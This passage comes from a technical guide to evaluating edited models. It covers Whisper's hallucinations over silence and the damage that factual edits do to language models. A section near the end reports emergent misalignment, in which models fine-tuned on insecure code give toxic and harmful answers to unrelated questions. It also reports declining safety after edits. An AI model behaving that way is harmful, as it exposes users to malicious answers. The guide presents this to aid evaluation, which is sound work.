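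|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean, WER | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Speech mixed with noise, WER | 34.5% | 51.1% | 41.6% |
| Real Malaysian speech, WER | 31.8% | 42.3% | 35.4% |
| FLEURS, median CER of 58 languages | 0.075 | 1.051 | 0.097 |

An evaluator with only the clean set would have rated large-v3 and malaysian-v2 as equal. Malaysian-v2 did a point better than its own base model on test-clean, but its WER in noise rose by 9.5 points and its CER in the typical language became more than ten times as high. Its CER was below 0.15 in only two of the 58 languages, compared with 35 for large-v3. Oddly, it also did worse than its base on Malaysian speech. Runaway repetition may explain part of that loss, as it does for a related model discussed below.

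Zolkepli, who works for the Malaysian company Scicom, wanted to stop large-v3 from writing over silence without making it miss real speech. That required a benchmark that measured both errors.

### The benchmark

The main benchmark has eight parts, with 11,852 clips in total.

| Part | Clips | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone at six levels and seven lengths | 42 | Nothing |
| Music | 600 | Nothing |
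| Other sounds, with labels showing no voices | 1,168 | Nothing |
| A word or phrase repeated a known number of times | 1,440 | The same number of repeats |
| Speech mixed with noise at five levels | 1,200 | The transcript |
| Real Malaysian speech | 4,694 | The transcript |
| A single phrase spoken alone | 88 | The phrase |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2,620 | The transcript |

The room tone, music and other sounds measure the fault itself. The music labels don't rule out singing, so the other sounds are a safer test. The repeated words can show whether a model writes too many repeats or leaves the words out altogether.

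As opposite cases, Zolkepli added 6,267 synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 83 languages. Each model transcribed every clip three times: on its own, with two seconds of digital silence on each side, and with two seconds of room tone on each side. The digital silence is a control, since Whisper already pads short recordings with it.

Another part is real recordings on which a model had failed. Zolkepli mined 4,689 of them from public corpora and took 3,607 more from earnings calls in which people had marked the invented words. The earnings calls probably come from the dataset in *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), which was built from the clips on which seven recognisers disagreed most. Selecting for disagreement makes failures common, so the failure rate on these clips isn't an estimate for ordinary calls. Zolkepli split the collection into training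 and test clips by source recording, because two clips from one call can be almost the same.

The last part is FLEURS, with 20 sentences read aloud in each of 58 languages. Zolkepli scored each language separately before averaging, so that a language with many clips couldn't hide the collapse of another. All models used greedy decoding and had to identify the language themselves. Zolkepli also turned off temperature fallback, Whisper's feature for retrying with some randomness when a transcript looks faulty.

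### Quiet models that miss speech

Mesolitica also fine-tuned the turbo version of Whisper, and included audio without speech in the training data to reduce hallucinations. The resulting model, malaysian-turbo-v3, wrote far less over silence than the other four existing models that Zolkepli tested.

| Test | turbo | malaysian-turbo-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of room tone with words in the output | 59.5% | 16.7% |
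| Clips of music with words in the output | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Clips of other sounds with words in the output | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 68.0% | 41.1% |
| LibriSpeech test-clean, WER | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| FLEURS, median CER of 58 languages | 0.078 | 1.259 |

Anyone who measured only hallucinations would have chosen this model, although it missed more than half of the spoken phrases. It also returned nothing for 58.0% of the clips with repeated words. Like the toy recogniser with the lowered bias, it seems to have become less likely to output any text. Room tone around the spoken phrases lowered its recovery from 41.1% to 35.4%, while large-v3 fell only from 69.8% to 68.5%.

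Zolkepli concludes that malaysian-turbo-v3 matches the base model on LibriSpeech, but the paper's table gives 10.6% for malaysian-turbo-v3 and 3.5% for the base model. Even the clean set would have revealed this problem. Zolkepli also describes malaysian-turbo-v3 as the model that recovered the fewest spoken phrases, although malaysian-v2 recovered only 31.3%.

Across the five models, those that wrote more over non-speech tended to recover more phrases (correlation 0.63). With only five models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in four, so this is weak evidence of a general trade-off between staying silent on non-speech and recovering phrases. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found clearer evidence of a trade-off when they applied their activation change to Whisper-medium and varied the no-speech probability above which the software discards a transcript. Lowering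 this threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 cut hallucinations on non-speech clips from 7.85% to 2.89%, but raised the share of LibriSpeech recordings wrongly discarded from 4.76% to 10.91%.

Moving the threshold only exchanges words written over noise for missed speech, or the reverse. To show that an edit has done more than this, an evaluator needs to find that the model writes fewer words over noise and recovers real speech at least as well as before.

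### How a few loops distort a mean

On real Malaysian speech, malaysian-turbo-v3 had a WER of 60.7%, nearly twice turbo's 31.8%. About 1% of its transcripts contained a loop, and excluding the clips that produced them lowered its WER to 33.9%. If all the clips were equally long, the looping ones would need an average WER of about 2,700% to account for this drop, or about 270 errors in a ten-word clip.

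Removing the loops also lowered the model's WER on speech in noise from 58.7% to 25.6%. The lower figure covers only the model's ordinary transcripts, so it doesn't measure overall reliability. Zolkepli calls 25.6% the best result of the five models, but the other four scores still include their loops. A fair comparison would leave out the same clips for every model. It would also report the loop rate separately, because a page of one repeated word is a real problem for the person who receives it.

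For each clip with repeated words, Zolkepli measured looping by dividing the number of repeats in the transcript by the number spoken. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for large-v3, 18.3 for turbo, 55.0 for malaysian-v2 and 73.3 for malaysian-turbo-v3. The worst loops came from malaysian-turbo-v3, which also deleted repeated speech most often.

Other tests have produced similar distortions. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) tested recognisers on speech that software had cleaned up, and looping gave Whisper word accuracies (100% minus WER) as low as −2,061%, equivalent to a WER of 2,161%. On the difficult clips in HALAS, NVIDIA's recogniser Canary-1B-Flash had a WER of 110.5%, compared with 74.16% for Whisper large-v2. But Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in only 30.4% of Canary's transcripts, compared with 43.8% of large-v2's. Canary looped more often (3.1% of clips against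 1.3%), which may explain much of its higher WER.

Changing the weights can make loops more common for particular speakers. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) stored the weights of Whisper's smallest version in 4 bits. For speakers with a Kanuri accent, from West Africa, the loop rate rose from 4.55% to 30.30% (from 3 to 20 of 66 clips). The same treatment of large-v3 produced no significant increase for any accent. Small versions of Whisper also loop more often before anyone alters them. In *WaxalNet* (2026), a test on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, even fine-tuned versions looped, at rates of 1.2% for Whisper-Tiny and 0.6% for Whisper-Small. One transcript repeated "emiti" over 100 times.

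Decoding settings can hide loops, and they may help one model far more than the other. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) tested Whisper-small on speech from people with dysarthria, which weakens control of the muscles used in speaking. The unadapted model had a CER of 103.57%. The researchers then barred the decoder from repeating any three-token sequence, switched to beam search and limited each transcript's length based on the length of the recording. These changes lowered the unadapted model's CER by 26.01 points, but lowered the adapted versions' CER by only 1.85 to 4.63 points. More than 20 points of the apparent benefit of adaptation had therefore come from the original decoding settings.

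Zolkepli's greedy decoding is a reasonable way to test the weights on their own. An engineer who plans to use other decoding settings should repeat the comparison with those settings, since an edit that removes loops may help little if the software already blocks them.

### The 33 pairs of fine-tunes

Zolkepli suspected that Mesolitica's training had taught Whisper to output an empty transcript, but not when to do so. The training data paired noise with empty transcripts, but it contained no recordings of people actually saying the phrases that the noise clips train the model to suppress. *Calm-Whisper*'s data also lacked such recordings.

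Zolkepli merged four public lists into 40,891 phrases that Whisper invents, in 100 languages. Most were long fragments that appeared only once, so Zolkepli kept the 3,882 that appeared at least twice, which had a median length of two words. Zolkepli then used text-to-speech systems to generate clips of the phrases, transcribed the clips with Whisper large-v3, and kept those whose transcripts were close enough to the phrase. The limit was looser for languages that Whisper transcribes badly. In 33 languages almost every clip seemed to have the same voice, so Zolkepli added other voices in 26 languages to reduce the risk that the model would learn one speaker's way of saying a phrase.

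The collection has 29,112 clips, of which 22,845 were for training and the rest were the test clips described above. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 with and without the training clips.

| Training audio | Clips | Target transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds without speech | 16,983 | Empty |
| Music | 7,170 | Empty |
| Room tone | 59 | Empty |
| Real recordings on which a model had failed | 3,656 | Empty |
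| Malay speech | 5,801 | The spoken words |
| Repeated words | 2,514 | The exact number of repeats |
| Synthetic phrases, in half of the runs | 22,845 | The phrase |

Zolkepli tried 33 training configurations. Thirty used LoRA, with ranks from 8 to 128 and three learning rates. Fifteen of these adapted only the attention matrices, and the other fifteen also adapted the feed-forward matrices. The LoRA runs trained between 7.9 million parameters (0.51% of the total) and 230.7 million (13%). The remaining three configurations trained the whole model.

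Each configuration ran once with the synthetic phrases and once without, for a total of 66 runs of 1,000 steps, with 16 clips per step. The two runs in a pair used the same rank and learning rate, so comparing them isolates the effect of the phrases.

### What the phrases changed

In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the phrases reduced the share of voice-free recordings for which the model wrote words. It improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs. The median changes were −11.8 and +18.6 percentage points, respectively. The table gives three pairs, all with the attention and feed-forward matrices adapted at the highest LoRA learning rate. The FLEURS figures are means over languages, so they are higher than the medians in the earlier tables.

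| Version of large-v3 | Voice-free clips with words | Spoken phrases recovered | WER on test-clean | FLEURS, mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.305 |
| Rank 16, without phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 0.537 |
| Rank 16, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 0.385 |
| Rank 64, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 0.680 |
| Rank 64, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.398 |
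| Rank 128, without phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 0.839 |
| Rank 128, with phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 0.464 |

Of the 66 runs, the one at rank 128 without the phrases wrote words for the fewest voice-free clips, 7.1%, but it recovered only 29.2% of the spoken phrases. The matching run with the phrases wrote words for 24.1% of the clips and recovered 81.6% of the phrases. This pair and the one at rank 64 are the only two in which adding the phrases increased the words written over voice-free audio. In both pairs, the run without the phrases wrote fewer words over that audio partly because it also missed real speech.

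In 30 pairs, both runs kept the WER on test-clean at or below 4.0%, which Zolkepli treats as the limit for a usable model. The runs without the phrases in these pairs wrote slightly less over voice-free audio than the unedited model, but they still wrote words for 79.9–97.9% of the voice-free clips, and all recovered fewer phrases than the unedited model. Adding the phrases reduced the words over voice-free audio in all 30 pairs.

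Almost none of this showed up on the clean set. Most runs had a WER on test-clean between 3.4% and 3.7%, and the median difference within pairs was zero. On FLEURS, all 66 runs damaged the model's performance across languages. Adding the phrases reduced this damage in 31 pairs, probably in part because 92% of the collection isn't English. Even so, the lowest mean CER was 0.381, compared with 0.305 before editing.

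A mean over languages can be misleading. The unedited model's mean is four times its median, because its CER is 1.81 in Amharic and 1.58 in Khmer but about 0.01 in Spanish. In the run Zolkepli chose as best, at rank 64 with the phrases, the mean rose by 0.093. CER could have risen slightly in every language, or by 0.9 in each of six languages. The median would help to distinguish these cases, but Zolkepli doesn't report it for the fine-tunes.

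Choosing models by training loss, the quantity that training minimises, would have selected the wrong ones. The median final loss of the LoRA runs was 0.322 without the phrases and 0.621 with them, although the runs with the phrases did better on nearly every test. The loss was lower without the phrases because more of the training clips had an empty transcript (77%, compared with 47% with the phrases), which is easy to predict.

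With the phrases in the training data, adapting both the feed-forward and attention matrices left fewer words over voice-free audio than adapting attention alone in all 15 comparisons at the same rank and learning rate. A rank-8 run that adapted both, with 14.4 million trainable parameters, reduced the share of voice-free audio with words to 69.5%, while an attention-only run with 62.9 million left it at 89.6%. Without the phrases, adapting both helped in only 7 of the 15 comparisons.

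Zolkepli's conclusion that a model learns to stop in its feed-forward layers is too strong, because Wang and colleagues made Whisper write much less over silence by training only attention heads. They also trained for longer, going through 105 hours of audio five times. Zolkepli's runs without the phrases got through less than half of their data, or about 45 hours of audio with an empty transcript. Longer training might have made attention-only adapters write less over silence, and made more of the runs without the phrases write almost nothing.

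### How far to trust the result

The 31 pairs are good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one lucky choice of rank or learning rate. But they aren't independent experiments, because every run used the same random seed and test clips, and the runs in each half used the same training data. One attention-only run without the phrases failed, with a WER of 98.5% on test-clean, while its partner trained normally. Zolkepli credits the phrases with preventing the failure, but without more seeds, nobody can tell whether that run was just unlucky.

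Adding the phrases also brought in thousands of short spoken clips in 83 languages and cut the share of empty transcripts, so the pairs differ in more than the presence of particular phrases. Zolkepli regards that shift in balance as how the method works, not as a flaw in the comparison. But if the balance is what matters, recordings of ordinary phrases might work just as well, and nobody would need to collect the phrases Whisper invents. A third set of runs with ordinary phrases from the same text-to-speech systems would settle this.

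The recovery scores also come from synthetic speech. The fine-tuned models were trained and tested on speech from the same systems, so they may have become better at recognising synthetic voices as well as the phrases. The small set of 88 real recordings of single phrases could help check this, but Zolkepli's tables give no scores for them. The tables also omit the fine-tunes' error rates on Malaysian speech and speech in noise, the two tests that exposed malaysian-v2's weakness, so the best run might have the same weakness.

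Several of the headline figures are less certain than they look:

- The hallucination rate on room tone fell from 61.9% to 2.4% in the chosen run. With 42 clips, that is a drop from 26 clips to one, and a 95% interval for the edited model's rate reaches about 13%.
- Twenty clips per language are enough to detect a collapse in a language but not a small loss.
- The unedited model's 99.9% on voice-free recordings largely reflects the choice of clips, which Zolkepli mined from that model's failures.
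- Zolkepli describes no separate validation set for picking the best of the 66 runs, so the winner's scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

Another doubt is that some of the voice-free test clips may have been in the training data, although Zolkepli reports keeping all test clips out of it. Zolkepli reports scoring the fine-tunes on 4,421 voice-free recordings. The collection contains only 4,689 mined clips, so about 270 would remain for training, but Zolkepli trained on 3,656 clips from the same collection. The others would have to be earnings calls, most of which contain speech, yet all 3,656 clips had an empty target transcript. Their average length of 9.5 seconds is also closer to AudioSet's ten-second clips than to the mostly shorter excerpts in HALAS. If test clips were in the training data, the 47.8% is too favourable. The comparison within pairs would be less affected, because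 both runs drew on the same clips and the runs without the phrases were trained on them more often.

The choice of the best run is debatable even if the figures are right. That run's WER on test-clean is 4.1%, just over Zolkepli's limit of 4.0%, so the unanimous result excludes its pair and two others. The rank-16 run with the phrases left WER on test-clean at 3.5%, recovered almost as many phrases (81.0% against 82.7%) and did slightly less damage on FLEURS. However, it wrote words for 61.1% of the voice-free clips, compared with 47.8% for the chosen run. A company that transcribes many languages might reasonably prefer the rank-16 run, but one that mainly processes recordings with long silences might not.

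The study is a company preprint, and Zolkepli points out that one of the recommended text-to-speech systems is the company's own. The benchmark and the synthetic phrases are public, which makes the work easier to check. The tests have no telephone recordings, and the synthetic phrases include only 11 clips in Chinese and 4 in Tamil, although Malaysian speakers often mix both languages with Malay and English.

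Another option is to leave the weights alone. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, which uses a separate voice activity detector to remove stretches without speech before Whisper runs. WhisperX lowered the average hallucination rate on three collections of noises to 5.24%, and its WER on test-clean was 2.67%, compared with 4.06% for Whisper alone in their set-up. A separate detector can also process audio before it reaches software like vLLM, where Zolkepli argues that such safeguards disappear. Its weak point is probably quiet speech, which it may remove along with the noise. LibriSpeech contains too little quiet speech to show how often this happens.

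## Worked example: editing facts in language models

Malaysian-v2 matched Whisper large-v3 on clean read English and did much worse on almost everything else. Language models can show the same pattern after engineers edit facts in them. The clean test for a factual edit is usually a set of questions about neighbouring facts and a few short benchmarks such as MMLU. The stress sets cover multi-step reasoning, longer writing, prompts from real users, and behaviour such as responses to harmful requests.

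### The first studies of general abilities

Early papers on editing mostly reported whether the edit worked and whether a sample of unrelated answers stayed the same. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, added eight tasks unrelated to the edited facts, including school mathematics, dialogue, summarisation and judging whether a review was positive. They edited GPT-2 XL and two seven-billion-parameter Llama models with facts from ZsRE, using ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a small weight change. KN finds individual neurons linked to a fact and alters them.

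A single KN edit to the first Llama model changed less than 1% of its parameters but lowered its scores on all eight tasks almost to zero. Guessing would score about 50% on the tasks with only two possible answers, so the model had probably stopped giving recognisable answers. With ROME, scores fell more gradually, fluctuating as edits accumulated. MEND and MEMIT can make many edits at once, and larger batches usually did more harm.

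Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to updates that change the weights too much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the others to zero. It reduced the damage and kept over 94% of the editing performance, which suggests that much of a typical update isn't needed for the edit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested longer sequences of edits, applying each edit to the model produced by the previous one. Most methods preserved Llama 2's benchmark scores for fewer than 20 edits. PMET, a method similar to MEMIT, preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made little difference under MEMIT. The result for MEND is unclear because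 the paper's text lists it among the methods that degrade the model's abilities, but a figure caption says it preserves them.

A rough calculation shows how individually harmless edits can add up. In the earlier example with two coordinates, one edit caused a mean squared disturbance of 0.0099 on ordinary inputs, compared with 1 on its target. If every edit pushes in an unrelated direction, the squared disturbances add, so 100 edits reach 0.99, which is about as large as the change a single edit makes to its own target. If all the edits push in the same direction, 10 are enough to reach that level. Real models have many layers, and later edits start from altered weights, so this calculation can't predict how many edits a particular model will tolerate.

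### Collapse after one edit, and perplexity as an alarm

Sometimes a single ROME edit is enough to ruin a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model could no longer write coherent text. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so they looked for a cheaper warning sign and chose perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens,

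perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, given all the earlier ones. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The calculation needs no reference answers. Yang and colleagues used sentences from books, Wikipedia and other web pages, and found that as few as 50 sentences were enough for a quick check.

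They then made tens of thousands of CounterFact edits with ROME, each to a fresh copy of the model. Perplexity rose above 1,000, their threshold for collapse, in 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2. Fewer than 1% of edits caused collapse, so it would be easy to miss in an average over all of them. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and cut its accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, from 75.4% to 51.9%, little better than guessing.

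The usual locality score can also miss a collapse, as two of the edits to GPT-2 XL show:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | Accuracy on PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.39 | 70.8% |
| Maker of the product Motion changed from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 54.6% |
| Headquarters of Vanderbilt University moved from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 70.8% |

The first edit severely damaged the model despite perfect locality, while the second did no measurable general harm despite a locality of zero. That zero may still reflect a real side effect on a neighbouring fact, which perplexity is too broad a measure to detect.

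A software fault probably caused many of these collapses. The edited layer's weights changed far more in a collapsed Llama 2 than in a stable one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later switched to a corrected version, R-ROME, because the original code handled the keys inconsistently. ROME's formula divides by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, and if the software mixes two versions of k∗ there, the divisor can be close to zero and the update becomes enormous. This would fit the pattern of harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Most of them had as their subject a single common word at the start of the prompt, and such a word has a very different key when other text precedes it.

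A threshold of 1,000 detects collapse but can miss serious damage. Yang and colleagues collected the 107 edits that had caused collapse in at least one model and compared them with 107 ordinary edits, applying the edits in each group one after another. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU. Natural Questions contains open questions that people typed into a search engine.

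| Version of Llama 2 | Perplexity | MMLU (four subjects) | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.25 | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| 107 ordinary edits with ROME | 37.5 | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| 107 ordinary edits with MEMIT | 99.8 | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| 107 harmful edits with ROME | About 119 billion | 25.4% | 0.0% |

After editing with MEMIT, the model could answer almost none of the open questions, even though its perplexity stayed far below 1,000. Perplexity had grown to 2.7 times its original value, so a rise relative to the base model is a better warning than a fixed threshold. But a relative comparison won't reveal narrow damage, because perplexity rises by only 0.7% if one token in every thousand becomes a thousand times less likely.

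### Supplying the answer or letting the model write

Many editing papers score answers by teacher forcing. The evaluator appends the reference answer to the question and checks, at each position, whether the model's most likely token matches the next token of that answer. As Liu and colleagues explain, each prediction depends on the correct earlier tokens, not on the tokens the model would have generated itself.

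Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. When generating freely, the edited model might answer "Albert Einstein". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first word wrong, but the software then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model may well complete the name. If each word is one token, it scores two out of three, even though it would not have produced the name on its own.

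Yang and colleagues (2025) tested editing methods under realistic conditions using QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering sets. The edits corrected the model's wrong answers, which is closer to practical use than inserting deliberate falsehoods, as CounterFact does. On Llama 2, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. GRACE pulled the average down with a score of 1.2%, but even R-ROME reached only 58.5%.

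The next table separates the reasons, using Llama 3 and 3,000 of the questions. Each edit started from the unedited model, and each row makes one more change to the test. FT-M is a form of ordinary fine-tuning. WISE stores edited knowledge in a side memory and uses either that memory or the original weights for each query.

| How the evaluator tested the edited fact | FT-M | R-ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
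|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Free generation, cut to the reference's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini judges the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

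Scores for all four methods fall most at the last step, more than they do in the change from teacher forcing to free generation. When their output was not cut off, the edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One repeated Röntgen's name over and over, much as Whisper repeats a phrase. Another correctly dated April Fools' Day to April 1st, then added something false. The evaluator should check how often the unedited model also runs on, since the edit may not be the cause of some of these failures.

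Free generation also changes the measured side effects, though it doesn't always make them look worse. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, scored models with both teacher forcing and free generation after a long sequence of edits. With AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, success on the edited prompts was 98.6% under teacher forcing and 20.1% in free generation. On unrelated questions, free generation lowered AlphaEdit's score on Llama 3.1 from 32.4% to 20.9% but raised it on Qwen2.5 from 36.1% to 51.3%. Giving the original and edited models the same preceding text is still the right way to compare their probabilities token by token, but evaluators need free generation to find out what users will read.

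Under free generation, long sequences of edits look very bad. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits to Llama 3, one at a time:

| Method | New answer given | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| R-ROME | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 7.2% | 10.4% |

GRACE has perfect locality mainly because its edits almost never take effect. No method succeeded on as many as 30% of the 1,000 edits in any of the batch tests. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in a single batch, so a result for one large batch is weak evidence of how a model will perform if it receives the same edits over several months. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add 100 facts in five groups of 20, success on the first group fell sharply as later groups were added. Evaluators therefore need to keep retesting old edits as well as the latest ones.

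### Adding memory instead of changing weights

By September 2026, researchers had many methods meant to avoid this damage. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them on five language models, using results from cancer research. It applied 283 updates from 2025 onwards in 48 weekly batches. A typical update states that one combination of drugs works less well than another for colon cancer. The locality questions came from the same branch of oncology as the updates but concerned a different disease.

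MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the two methods that edit the original weights directly, heavily damaged locality and general abilities. MEMIT raised average accuracy on the updates themselves by 21 points, but AlphaEdit lowered it by 9 despite its null-space projection. When the models had to compare treatments in their own words, scores fell by as much as 59 points.

Methods that add a separate memory mostly avoided this, but some did so because they rarely applied their edits. GRACE stores each edit with a key and applies it only when a query is close enough to that key. It raised accuracy by 46 points on the original questions but only 0.5 points on reworded ones. MEMOIR, also a memory method, gained 60 points on the original questions and 51 on reworded ones with little loss of locality, but its accuracy on earlier updates fell by 32 points as new ones arrived. WISE did more damage, lowering general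 competence by about 10%. Continued training with low-rank adapters fell between the two groups, raising accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and 36 on reworded ones while lowering general abilities by roughly 3.5% to 5.6%.

The results depend on the facts as well as the method. When Thede and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of changing facts from Wikidata, MEMIT lost only 1.9 points of locality. That test covered only two models, and its locality score compares the number of correct answers before and after editing, so new errors and corrections can cancel. Still, the loss was much smaller than in oncology, possibly because comparisons of cancer treatments are so similar that editing one changes many others.

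Better training objectives also help. In the earlier comparison after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, KLOD had much better locality than LocFT-BF but somewhat worse generalisation. On Qwen2.5, Jeong and colleagues found that KLOD scored higher on both generalisation (68.10% against 55.20%) and locality (29.45% against 8.13%). Even so, more than two thirds of the KLOD-edited model's predictions on unrelated prompts no longer matched those of the base model.

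Jeong and colleagues describe these edits as sequential, but KLOD trains on all 3,000 together, in shuffled batches over several passes, so a later edit has less chance to overwrite an earlier one. The experiment shows how well KLOD makes many edits at once. An engineer who expects to make a few edits every week would have to test weekly edits separately.

### What short benchmarks leave out

General benchmarks are easy to run and can reveal a collapse, but they are poor at ranking methods that leave the model working. Jeong and colleagues also measured average performance on five general tasks, including mathematics, MMLU and translation. These are some of their results for Llama 3 after 3,000 edits:

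| Method | Source of the edits | General tasks | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 62.11% | 100% |
| UltraEdit | CounterFact | 60.80% | 6.38% |
| KLOD | CounterFact | 60.77% | 44.75% |
| LocFT-BF | ZsRE | 62.10% | 51.24% |

UltraEdit and KLOD scored almost the same on the general tasks, but KLOD preserved seven times as many of the unrelated predictions. With ZsRE edits, LocFT-BF showed no measurable loss on the general tasks but changed about half of the unrelated predictions.

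Xiong and colleagues found a similar contrast after single edits of long passages. For each edit, they prepared a random passage, a short unrelated fact, and a Wikipedia passage on a related subject that didn't repeat the edited facts. They then measured how closely the edited model's output on these items resembled the base model's. On one of their two datasets, seven methods lost between 0.08 and 1.17 points of MMLU accuracy, but between 16.56 and 22.80 points of similarity. On the other dataset, AnyEdit had the largest MMLU loss but the best similarity score.

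Any rewording lowers the similarity score, even a harmless one, whereas the MMLU score changes only when the model picks a different one of four answers. The larger falls in similarity therefore don't mean that the edits did 20 times as much harm as the MMLU results suggest. The wider spread still makes the purpose-built items more useful for telling methods apart. Finding out whether the changed passages are worse requires checking the facts in them.

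Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage to a model's writing. Jung and colleagues ran several benchmarks on Llama 3.1 after a sequence of edits. Winogrande and ARC are multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, respectively. SQuADv2 consists of questions about passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions, such as a minimum length.

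| Version of Llama 3.1 | Winogrande | ARC | SQuADv2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.8% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| Edited with WISE | 73.8% | 77.8% | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 71.6% | 77.2% | 65.4% | 48.1% |

WISE looks slightly safer than AlphaEdit on the multiple-choice tests but is far worse on the other two. A model can rank four given answers correctly even when it can no longer write a usable one. AlphaEdit gained 15 points on SQuADv2, although nobody trained the model to do better there. The edits may have taught it to give shorter answers, which would help on this benchmark but could annoy a user who wanted an explanation.

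Reasoning tests should therefore require the model to write out its steps. In a six-step mathematics problem, an error in the second step usually makes the later steps wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to show than in a question with a one-word answer. Long replies to real prompts also give small disturbances more chances to show. QAEdit can't replace either kind of test because its questions and answers are short.

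### Conduct after narrow training

Training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models learned to write insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of Qwen2.5 for programming.

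The damage appeared in conversations unrelated to programming. An evaluator who tested only the trained task would have found the kind of code the model was trained to write. Tests on neighbouring tasks, such as code in another language, might also have missed the problem.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code with an educational purpose, and neither produced the effect. The educational control is more informative because those models also learned to write insecure code, but with a different stated reason. Whether an edit is likely to affect conduct may therefore depend on the context of the training examples, and checking the target outputs alone isn't enough to tell.

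This kind of fine-tuning changes a model more than a rank-one factual edit does, so its effects don't show that correcting a date could make a chatbot malicious. However, there is some evidence that models are less safe after ordinary factual edits. Li and colleagues tested edited models on TruthfulQA, where the answer choices include common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, where the model judges whether a statement is toxic. Safety declined somewhat after only a few dozen edits, even in instruction-tuned models.

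With many of the methods, the model's safety scores improved after 100 edits. Both tests offer a fixed choice of answers, so if editing damages a model and it starts to guess, its score moves towards chance. This counts as an improvement if the original model scored below chance. A model that returns an empty string also produces no insults. Safety scores are hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows that the model still works.

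A conduct set should consist of open-ended requests that both models answer in their own words. Some should be harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. Others should be ordinary requests for advice, since emergent misalignment appeared in answers to general questions. A few should be harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, to check that the edited model hasn't become too cautious. Harmful replies may be rare, so the evaluator should sample each prompt several times. If none of 300 independent replies is harmful, the true rate could still be about 1%.

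### A test plan for one edit

This example uses the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, and every test should be run on both models.

1. Ask for the edited fact in the original wording and in ten others, and let the model stop by itself.
2. Ask about 100 other native speakers of French, once with the question alone and once with the edited sentence in front of it, as in CounterFact+. Add 100 same-target controls, where "French" is the correct next word.
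3. Measure perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences. In the Llama 2 experiment, 107 ordinary ROME edits raised it by less than 1%, so a rise of several per cent after one edit is a reason to investigate.
4. Collect replies to 300 real user prompts and 50 conduct prompts, and read the pairs that differ most.
5. Run one multiple-choice benchmark and one that requires written answers.

Most of the effort should go into the second step, because a single edit is more likely to damage neighbouring facts than the whole model. The third step is mainly for detecting the rare cases where the model collapses.

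### A test plan for 1,000 edits

With 1,000 edits, broad damage becomes likely, and the evaluator also needs to know when it began.

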